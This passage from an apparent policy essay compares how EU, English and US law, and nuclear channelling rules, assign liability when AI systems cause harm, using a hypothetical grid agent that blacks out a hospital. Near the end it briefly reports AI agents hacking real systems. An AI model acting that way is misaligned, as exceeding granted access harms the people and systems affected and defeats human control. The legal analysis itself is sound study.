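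The Department's better argument is that Anthropic shapes each new model through training, and the armed forces cannot keep using an old one for ever. In September a federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the risk depended on what Anthropic does to its models, however noble its intentions. The dissenting judge thought that the law did not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use.

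That ruling left one designation in place. In August the district court had set aside another, made under a different law, as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so. Both sides accept that the Department may choose another supplier. MeriTalk reports that by June the Department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology.

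The two restrictions have different justifications. The limit on autonomous weapons rests largely on what Anthropic knows about its model, much as a crane maker states its crane's maximum load. Developers should be free to set such limits, and a deployer that ignores one should bear most of the responsibility for the harm that follows. The limit on surveillance rests partly on knowledge of the model, because Anthropic feared it could collect more about Americans than its users intended, but mainly on a view about what governments should do. Any supplier may turn down work it thinks is wrong, but knowing how a model behaves does not give a company special authority over what the law should allow.

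The timing of the developer's intervention also matters. If both sides agree on a limit in advance, the deployer can make other plans or buy elsewhere. But if the deployer has to call the developer during an operation, someone with no local knowledge, who may be asleep, becomes part of the chain of command. The Department was right to object to that arrangement in principle, whatever Anthropic's leaders said at the meeting. A power company should also object if its supplier has to approve emergency switching.

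A contract term cannot stop anything by itself, so it is not a layer of protection. Anthropic could not see a forbidden use, let alone block it, so its restrictions protected people only if the Department of Defense chose to follow them. Such terms also affect who answers for harm, and a developer's terms can be self-serving. For example, a contract with a small utility, which has less power to negotiate than the Department, might forbid any use of the model to control breakers while the developer's own engineers help connect the model to them. In that case, a court should give the clause little weight and judge the developer by the use it knew about and assisted.

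## Who is liable under the law in force

A contract between a developer and a deployer binds only those two companies. The patients in the hospital that lost power never agreed to it, so what they can recover depends on the general law.

The law in force contains two kinds of rule. Rules of conduct set out what companies must do before anything goes wrong, such as testing a system or training the people who watch it. A regulator enforces them, and a company that breaks one can be fined even if it hurt nobody. Rules of compensation determine who pays a person who has suffered harm. The EU's AI Act consists of rules of conduct. Its fines for breaching the main duties run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the money goes to the state, and the Act gives victims no claim for damages. Victims have to claim damages under product liability law or the law of negligence, where they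 can use a breach of a conduct rule as evidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these are AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of jobs such as optimising performance or automating a task. A system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

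A system can therefore qualify either by its purpose or by the consequences of its failure. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* also finds these two ways in the Commission's guidance. An integrator might try to avoid the duties by describing its grid agent as a tool for efficient switching, but the second way makes that harder because one wrong step by the agent can cut off a hospital.

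There is some doubt about whether the agent is high-risk. A note in the amendment stresses the purpose that the provider gives the system. Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as things that directly protect it but aren't needed for it to function, such as fire-alarm controls in a data centre. An agent that does the switching itself fits this description badly. But these notes cannot override the Act's articles, so a court would probably treat the agent as high-risk. This would hold even if an operator approved each step, because the Commission's draft guidelines do not exempt a system because people are involved, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

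Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. They must be able to:

- understand its limits and notice when it misbehaves
- stay aware of automation bias
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state

The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, the Act usually requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for infrastructure systems.

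Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. The grid company would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the agent and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the company had reason to think that the agent was dangerous even when used as instructed, it would have to stop using the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

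Article 26 names two of the five conditions under which a person works as a layer, competence and authority. Neither article expressly requires enough time, or information from a source other than the machine. A regulator could argue that oversight without these isn't "effective", but a company could also give its operator training, a stop button and the stale screen, and believe it had complied. The duty about data has a similar weakness. Input data under the deployer's control must be "relevant and sufficiently representative", a standard that suits a statistical sample better than a record of which cable is out of service today.

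A deployer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies such a system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

If the grid company connected a general office assistant to its breakers, it would become a provider by changing the assistant's purpose. The original provider would no longer be the provider of the modified system, but would have to share technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing.

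The original provider is exempt from this duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can easily add that statement to its standard terms. The exemption is fair to a developer that never wanted its model used in a power grid, but a company that ignores the warning will know less about how the model fails. Developers of general models still have separate documentation duties, which began in August 2025.

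The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the grid agent, start on 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley says lawmakers delayed them by 16 months because the technical standards weren't ready. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility that installs an agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties. It is unsettled whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a substantial modification, which would bring the agent under the rules.

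### Strict liability for software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness (Gibson Dunn, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. "Product" now includes stand-alone software, so an AI agent counts even if it is not built into a machine.

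The manufacturer is normally the company that develops the product or sells it under its own name. For the grid agent, that is the integrator. The model's developer can also be liable, as a component maker, but only if the model itself was defective. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes from other firms in the supply chain.

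A patient could hardly prove from the inside of a language model what was wrong with it. A court can therefore presume a defect in several situations, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In this case the court can presume the causal link too.

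The rule about mandatory requirements connects the Directive to the AI Act. If the integrator had designed the agent so that nobody could override it, in breach of Article 14, an injured patient could use the breach to establish a presumption of defect.

Only individuals can claim under the Directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property or data used professionally. After a blackout, a patient could claim for an injury and a family for spoiled food, but a company could not claim for a day's lost production at its factory. The Directive also drops the old €500 threshold for property damage. If an outage spoils €100 of food in each of 50,000 homes, a consumer organisation can now bring those claims together, for a total of €5 million.

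A company that merely uses a product is not its manufacturer, so most deployers are outside the Directive. The Directive does cover a deployer that builds an agent for its own use or substantially modifies someone else's, and a deployer that modifies an agent is liable for defects that result from the change. The Directive also counts electricity as a product, which complicates the position of power companies. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a network company liable under the older rules for a voltage surge that damaged a customer's appliances. An outage would probably not count as a defect, because the company supplied nothing rather than something dangerous.

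A patient seeking compensation from the grid company itself would therefore have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. According to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, the proposal covered fault-based claims for harm caused by an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

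This leaves the two main defendants under different rules. A patient who sues the integrator does not have to prove carelessness and can use the presumptions, while the rules for suing the grid company depend on where the accident happened. France, for example, holds the keeper of a thing liable, without proof of fault, for harm the thing causes, but lawyers disagree about whether software is a "thing". The Directive also needs national laws to take effect. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass them, and in March Gibson Dunn found published proposals only in Germany and the Netherlands.

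### The UK taskforce's statement on English law

England has no AI liability statute. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which promotes the use of English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how existing law would apply to unintended harm from AI. The statement does not bind courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

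The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* lists the difficulties that the taskforce attributes to autonomy: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user. An overcurrent relay, which opens a breaker without human action, would meet this definition if it were read alone, but it presents none of these difficulties.

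Companies in a supply chain will mostly divide liability among themselves by contract. Someone without a contract usually has to prove negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, caused the harm, and could have foreseen harm of that kind.

The duty of care is easiest to establish for those closest to the victim. A radiologist owes it to her patient whether or not she uses AI. The developer of a scan-reading tool may also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The developer of a general model will usually escape liability for remote harms, because the model has so many uses that a victim may struggle to show that a particular one was foreseeable. English courts are also reluctant to recognise a duty to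 an unlimited class of people.

Another of the taskforce's conclusions concerns causation, so it does not contradict this, though it may appear to. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A person's free decision can break the chain of causation between someone's carelessness and the harm, and the question is whether an AI's decision does the same. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports that the taskforce compared AI to a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain, even when the child acts deliberately. A careless developer that owed a duty is therefore unlikely to escape liability by blaming the AI's choice, but a victim still has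 to establish the duty.

How far developers of general-purpose models escape liability will depend on what they sell and to whom. If a developer advertised its model to electricity companies for use in control rooms, it could hardly claim that a power cut was unforeseeable.

The taskforce treats developers more leniently when criminals misuse their systems. It compares the developer of a general system to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will commit crimes but is not generally liable for them. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. The taskforce says a developer could still be liable for creating a "source of danger", such as a model that it knows is dangerous but releases without suitable safeguards, though it expects such cases to be rare.

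The taskforce also thinks that a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has sent out updates to fix risks. This could discourage safety work, because a cautious lawyer might advise against updates. Ramakrishnan similarly fears that liability discourages developers from investigating their models. A&O Shearman replies that the risk of leaving a known fault in place probably outweighs the incentive to withhold updates, because doing so could cause more accidents and would look careless if a duty did exist.

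Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. If a control-room employee carelessly opens the wrong breaker, the grid company pays for her mistake, but if an AI agent makes the same mistake, the victims have to show that some person or company was careless, perhaps in choosing, testing or supervising it. A company that took reasonable care could therefore reduce its liability by replacing the employee with the agent, even if the two erred equally often.

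Some duties close this gap because their holders cannot pass them on. A hospital trust that uses another firm's diagnostic AI can be liable for a fault in it even if the trust took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 would also help victims, but it probably covers AI only when the AI is part of a physical product. A patient hurt by a faulty surgical robot could claim under the Act, but one hurt by the same AI model running as a cloud service probably could not. If no one was careless in the second case, the patient would bear the loss. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether to bring software under the Act.

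A claim can succeed even if records are missing. English courts can draw conclusions against a defendant that failed to keep relevant evidence, and they can accept simulations that rerun a system with different inputs. The expert thought that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, which would therefore be a legal risk to the utilities too.

### California and Colorado

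The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law applies to developers, integrators and deployers.

AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable, so the victim still has to prove negligence or another basis for a claim. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The grid company could not deny responsibility on the grounds that the agent decided to open the breaker, but it could argue that it tested the agent properly and that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that the integrator was more to blame.

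The argument AB 316 forbids may be hard to distinguish from the one it allows. Matthias's claim that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do is, in court, an argument about foreseeability, which AB 316 allows. Its success will depend on whether a judge asks if the company could have foreseen the particular error, or only that some errors would occur.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before its main duties took effect. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and health care, and does not cover an agent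 that switches power lines.

This law is still a useful comparison with the others because it divides responsibility explicitly. In discrimination cases, courts must divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed, configured or agreed to by contract. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, but a developer that met its documentation duties keeps such protection against uses it never intended. A utility facing a one-sided contract would benefit from a similar rule for physical harm.

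Colorado's definition of human review is also stricter than the AI Act's definition of oversight. The reviewer must have authority and training, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output. That comes close to requiring independent information. But a consumer gets this review only on request, where it is commercially reasonable, and after an adverse decision, which would be too late for an operator with two minutes to prevent a blackout.

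### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to a page it linked to, the airline gave no refunds for completed travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

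British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. It understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

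AB 316 would bar the same argument in California. The taskforce expects an English court to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A European customer with the same complaint would have to rely on contract or consumer law, because the EU's new Directive does not cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

The case is weak evidence of how courts would assign liability for larger accidents. It was decided by a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. No developer took part, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and the airline.

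### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury had to divide responsibility for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, switched on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

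Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensatory damages.

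Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, wants the appeal court to reject what it sees as a new duty to fit non-standard safety features. That argument would help makers of new technology a good deal, because no safety feature is standard in an industry that has not yet agreed on any safeguards.

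Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, punitive damages would be about $128 million, and Tesla would owe a total of roughly $170 million.

AB 316 would have changed little, because Tesla blamed the driver rather than the car, which the California law expressly allows. The EU rules would have changed more, because under the new Directive another person's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. Tesla would have owed the full compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. However, European courts generally award far less for such injuries, and most do not award punitive damages. In Florida, punitive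 damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, so the jury's split of fault affects that total much less than its finding that Tesla deserved punishment.

Unlike the criminal case after the Uber crash in Tempe, this civil one held the company responsible as well as the driver.

### The hospital outage under three legal systems

Suppose the integrator sells the grid company its agent in 2028, when the EU rules apply in full, and the agent then cuts off the hospital. The likely results for an injured patient are these:

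| Party | EU | England | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Liable if the model itself was defective | Probably not liable | Probably not liable unless it helped to build the agent |
| Integrator | Probably strictly liable | Liable if careless | Liable if careless, perhaps strictly |
| Grid company | Depends on national law, usually on fault | Liable if careless | Liable if careless, unless utility law bars the claim |
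| Operator | Rarely pays personally | Rarely pays personally | Rarely pays personally |

In the EU, the patient would probably sue the integrator first. The integrator would answer that its software worked and that the grid company's maintenance record was wrong. But people are arguably entitled to expect an agent to check whether a cable is carrying current before relying on it to supply a hospital. If a court agreed, the integrator would owe the patient full compensation and could then try to recover some of it from the grid company. The developer has a good defence if its model reasoned correctly from the record it received.

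In England, the patient would have to prove carelessness, and the best evidence would be the company's decision to let an agent act at once on records that could be a day out of date. The company could not rely on the rule that people are rarely liable for failing to help, because opening a breaker is an act. The integrator resembles the developer of the radiologist's tool, because it knew that its agent would depend on maintenance records and should have known that they are sometimes wrong. The hospital would have to answer for its own generator, which started late. If several parties are liable for the same injury, the patient can collect full compensation from any of them.

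In California, each careless defendant can owe all of a victim's financial losses, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Suppose the patient has $1 million in medical costs, and a jury adds $2 million for suffering and assigns 60% of the fault to the grid company, 30% to the integrator and 10% to the developer. If the integrator is bankrupt, the patient can still collect the $1 million, but only 70% of the $2 million, for a total of $2.4 million. In England, the same patient could collect all $3 million from the grid company.

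The developer is less certain to be a defendant. California generally does not hold the supplier of a sound component liable for a defect in the finished product, unless the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component. A developer whose engineers helped connect the model to the breakers would lose much of that protection. Courts have also not settled when software counts as a product, which determines whether the integrator can be strictly liable.

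The grid company may have a defence unrelated to AI. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that state utility law barred a customer's suit over power cuts PG&E made to prevent wildfires, because the suit would interfere with the regulator's authority. Those cuts were deliberate and the regulator had approved the practice, so the ruling might not cover an accidental outage. If it did, the patient could recover nothing from the company that connected the agent to the hospital's supply.

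## Laws and bills that put liability on one party or shield another

Legislators can decide before an accident happens which company will pay for it. The strongest version is channelling, a legal rule that places all liability for one kind of accident on one party, whoever caused it. The nuclear industry has had such rules for more than 60 years.

### How nuclear law channels liability

Two treaties set the pattern: the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries everywhere. Both put liability on the "operator", meaning the company that runs the plant. It corresponds to the deployer of an AI system, not to the person at the controls. The main rules are these:

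- The plant operator pays for nuclear damage without proof of fault.
- Victims cannot sue its suppliers, such as the reactor's designer or the maker of a faulty valve.
- The plant operator can recover money from a supplier only if a written contract provides for it. It can also recover from a person who meant to cause the damage.
- It must hold insurance or other funds to cover its liability, which national law usually caps.

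Victims therefore know whom to claim from, and insurers can put all their money behind one policy. If insurers were willing to risk $500 million on an accident at one plant, but the plant and four suppliers each needed separate cover, the insurers would have to split the sum, perhaps into five policies of $100 million. Victims who could prove a case against only one of the five companies might then get a fifth of the money.

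The United States reaches a similar result through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, victims may sue a supplier, but the plant's insurance covers anyone who is liable for the accident, so the supplier normally pays nothing. After a serious release of radiation, the companies have to give up the defence that they were not at fault.

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two tiers of coverage. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the harm exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. The share is the same for every reactor above a minimum size (Congressional Research Service, 2025). An accident that did $5 billion of harm would therefore cost the site's insurers $500 million and the owners about $47 million per reactor. A further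 surcharge brings the total coverage to just over $16 billion, and beyond that Congress would have to decide whether to help.

Pooling gives each plant owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. Pooling has never been tested on a large scale. After the Three Mile Island accident, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and over the following 24 years the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

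### Who paid for Fukushima

The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi were a much harder test. Japan's law makes the plant operator liable without proof of fault and protects suppliers, but it doesn't cap the operator's liability. It exempts the operator if an exceptional natural disaster causes the damage. The government decided that this exemption did not cover the tsunami, so the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had to pay.

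By April 2025, TEPCO had paid about 11.55 trillion yen (roughly $80 billion), including decontamination costs, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). The law had required the company to hold 120 billion yen of cover for the plant, about 1% of that amount. In July 2026, TEPCO (2026) reported that it had received 188.9 billion yen under an indemnity contract with the state and 11.55 trillion yen in grants from a state-backed corporation. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies repay that support over decades, so electricity customers bear much of the cost.

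The law settled who owed the money, but TEPCO could not have paid it without the state. Victims still benefited considerably from not having to prove fault. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an Osaka court ordered the company to pay 103 people a total of about 90 million yen, regardless of any negligence. The same court held that the government was not liable, because the accident might have happened even if regulators had acted. In a separate case brought by shareholders, the Tokyo High Court found in 2025 that TEPCO's former executives could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami. If the victims had needed to prove negligence, they might have lost for a similar reason.

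General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which supplied the reactors, paid the victims nothing. Thousands of people sued them in Tokyo and lost, because the law allowed claims only against TEPCO. In 2020 a US appeals court applied the same Japanese law to reject claims against General Electric by American sailors who had joined the relief effort.

As a result, no court decided whether the suppliers' designs had made the accident worse. Most of the plant's emergency generators were in basements, where one flood disabled them together. A rule that let TEPCO recover money from its suppliers might have given designers a stronger reason to avoid that common-cause failure. But TEPCO had run the plant for 40 years and could have moved the generators at any time.

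### India's experiment with supplier liability

India tried a different rule in its 2010 nuclear liability law. As in other countries, the plant operator had to pay victims first, without proof of fault. But the operator could then recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or materials had caused the accident, even if their contract did not provide for it. Memories of the 1984 Bhopal disaster were still strong in India when the law was passed. Gas from a pesticide plant had killed thousands of people in the city, and many Indians thought the American parent company had paid far too little.

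Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* names this open-ended liability as a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to sell to India. In December 2025 India passed a replacement law, the SHANTI Act. Toppo's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (2025) explains that the new law removes the right to recover money for defective equipment. According to Mondaq's *SHANTI Act 2025*, money can now be recovered only if a written contract provides for it or if someone acted with intent to cause nuclear damage.

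The new Act caps the plant operator's liability at between 1 billion and 30 billion rupees, depending on the reactor's size. The old maximum was 15 billion. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) adds that the government covers the rest up to 300 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. That is a little over $400 million. Fukushima has cost well over 100 times as much. The Act takes effect on dates the government announces. According to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*, public consultation on the detailed rules began only in the second half of 2026.

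*Shared Liability* (Rathore, 2026) argues that India's old liability rule was a critical incentive for safety because suppliers knew they might have to pay. That is plausible for companies that sold to India, but the rule could not make a foreign reactor safer if its maker chose not to sell there. India's experience is better evidence that suppliers respond to liability than that liability made its reactors safer.

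### The UK's law on self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from a person to a company. A company that wants to sell a self-driving car must get it authorised and then answers to the regulator for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors cannot charge her if the car speeds or runs a red light. She must still be fit to take over when the car gives proper warning, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed company takes on the duties that person would have had.

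The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets a separate rule for compensation. When a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victims first, without proof of a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally at fault, including the manufacturer. Victims are paid quickly, as they are under channelling, but the manufacturer is not shielded from liability the way nuclear suppliers are.

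The insurance rule has been in force since 2021, though only for vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving. Ministers are bringing the 2024 Act into force in stages. They planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and to complete the system in the second half of 2027. Until a car is authorised, the person at the wheel is still legally its driver. A safety driver in a test like Uber's in Tempe could therefore still be prosecuted.

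### Three American AI bills

In February 2026, Illinois senators introduced two bills about catastrophes caused by AI. OpenAI backed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, and Anthropic backed SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had introduced the federal *AI LEAD Act*. None of the three has become law.

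| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million of computing | Mainly developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue of at least $500 million | Developers and deployers of almost any AI system |
| Harm | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage; also harm to children | Injury, death, property damage, financial loss and mental distress |
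| Effect on victims | Removes claims against the developer | Creates no new claims | Creates a federal claim |

SB 3444 would protect a developer that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol before release and follow it, and publish a report on its tests at release. It could skip both for a new model if it foresaw no material difference in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a US federal agency test its models. The law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

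A liability shield with a high harm threshold can protect a developer more when more people are hurt. A developer whose carelessness helped to injure 99 people could owe them damages, but it might owe nothing if the number reached 100. The shield also applies only if someone used the model for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or if the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. A developer could therefore have more protection when its model did something that would be a crime for a person than when the model made an ordinary error.

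OpenAI argued mainly for consistency. According to PPC Land (2026), its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois lawmakers that differing state rules could create friction without improving safety much. Supporters could add that a catastrophe might cost far more than any developer owns, so the threat of a larger judgment would add little deterrence. But the risk of losing everything it owned would still give a developer a strong reason to be careful, and the bill would remove that reason.

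Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that requiring intent or recklessness is unusual for very dangerous activities, where a company's state of mind typically does not matter. Another law professor, Gabriel Weil, objected that developers would get near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. The bill's sponsor, Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that sweeping relief was "highly unlikely" to survive. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

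Anthropic's preferred bill consists of rules of conduct, so it was not the reverse of OpenAI's. It would require safety plans, yearly outside audits and reports of serious incidents within 15 days, and would ban the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The bill's text provides only for civil penalties that the attorney general recovers, up to $1 million per violation for large developers, although Munis reported that developers would be liable for harm to children. Injured people would still have to rely on the general law.

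SB 3261 had no recorded vote either, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). Illinois instead enacted a related measure, SB 315, in July. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, audits begin in 2028, and victims get no right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

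The AI LEAD Act would put most liability on the developer, which the bill defines to include an integrator. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused harm by deliberately misusing it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money.

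The bill would give victims a second payer and stop developers from using contracts to escape liability unreasonably. But a grid company that used an agent as intended would owe nothing under the bill, even if it kept careless records and had no interlock. The company could still be liable under state negligence law, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises another concern, that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law. That could be unfair, and it couldn't have made companies more careful at the time.

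The AI LEAD Act was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Newer proposals followed a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked real systems. Hawley announced a plan to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for developers instead. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced the bill, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

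In the House, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI firms but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may also propose rules on when AI companies are responsible for harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

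### Would channelling work for AI on the grid?

SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability, as nuclear law protects suppliers, but without nuclear law's requirement that the liable party carry insurance to pay victims. If a grid agent had caused a regional disaster that met the bill's definition, victims could have claimed only from the integrator and the grid company, and both might have gone bankrupt before paying much. PPC Land reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Politico that compulsory insurance would be a decent step, because insurers would then try to work out the real risks.

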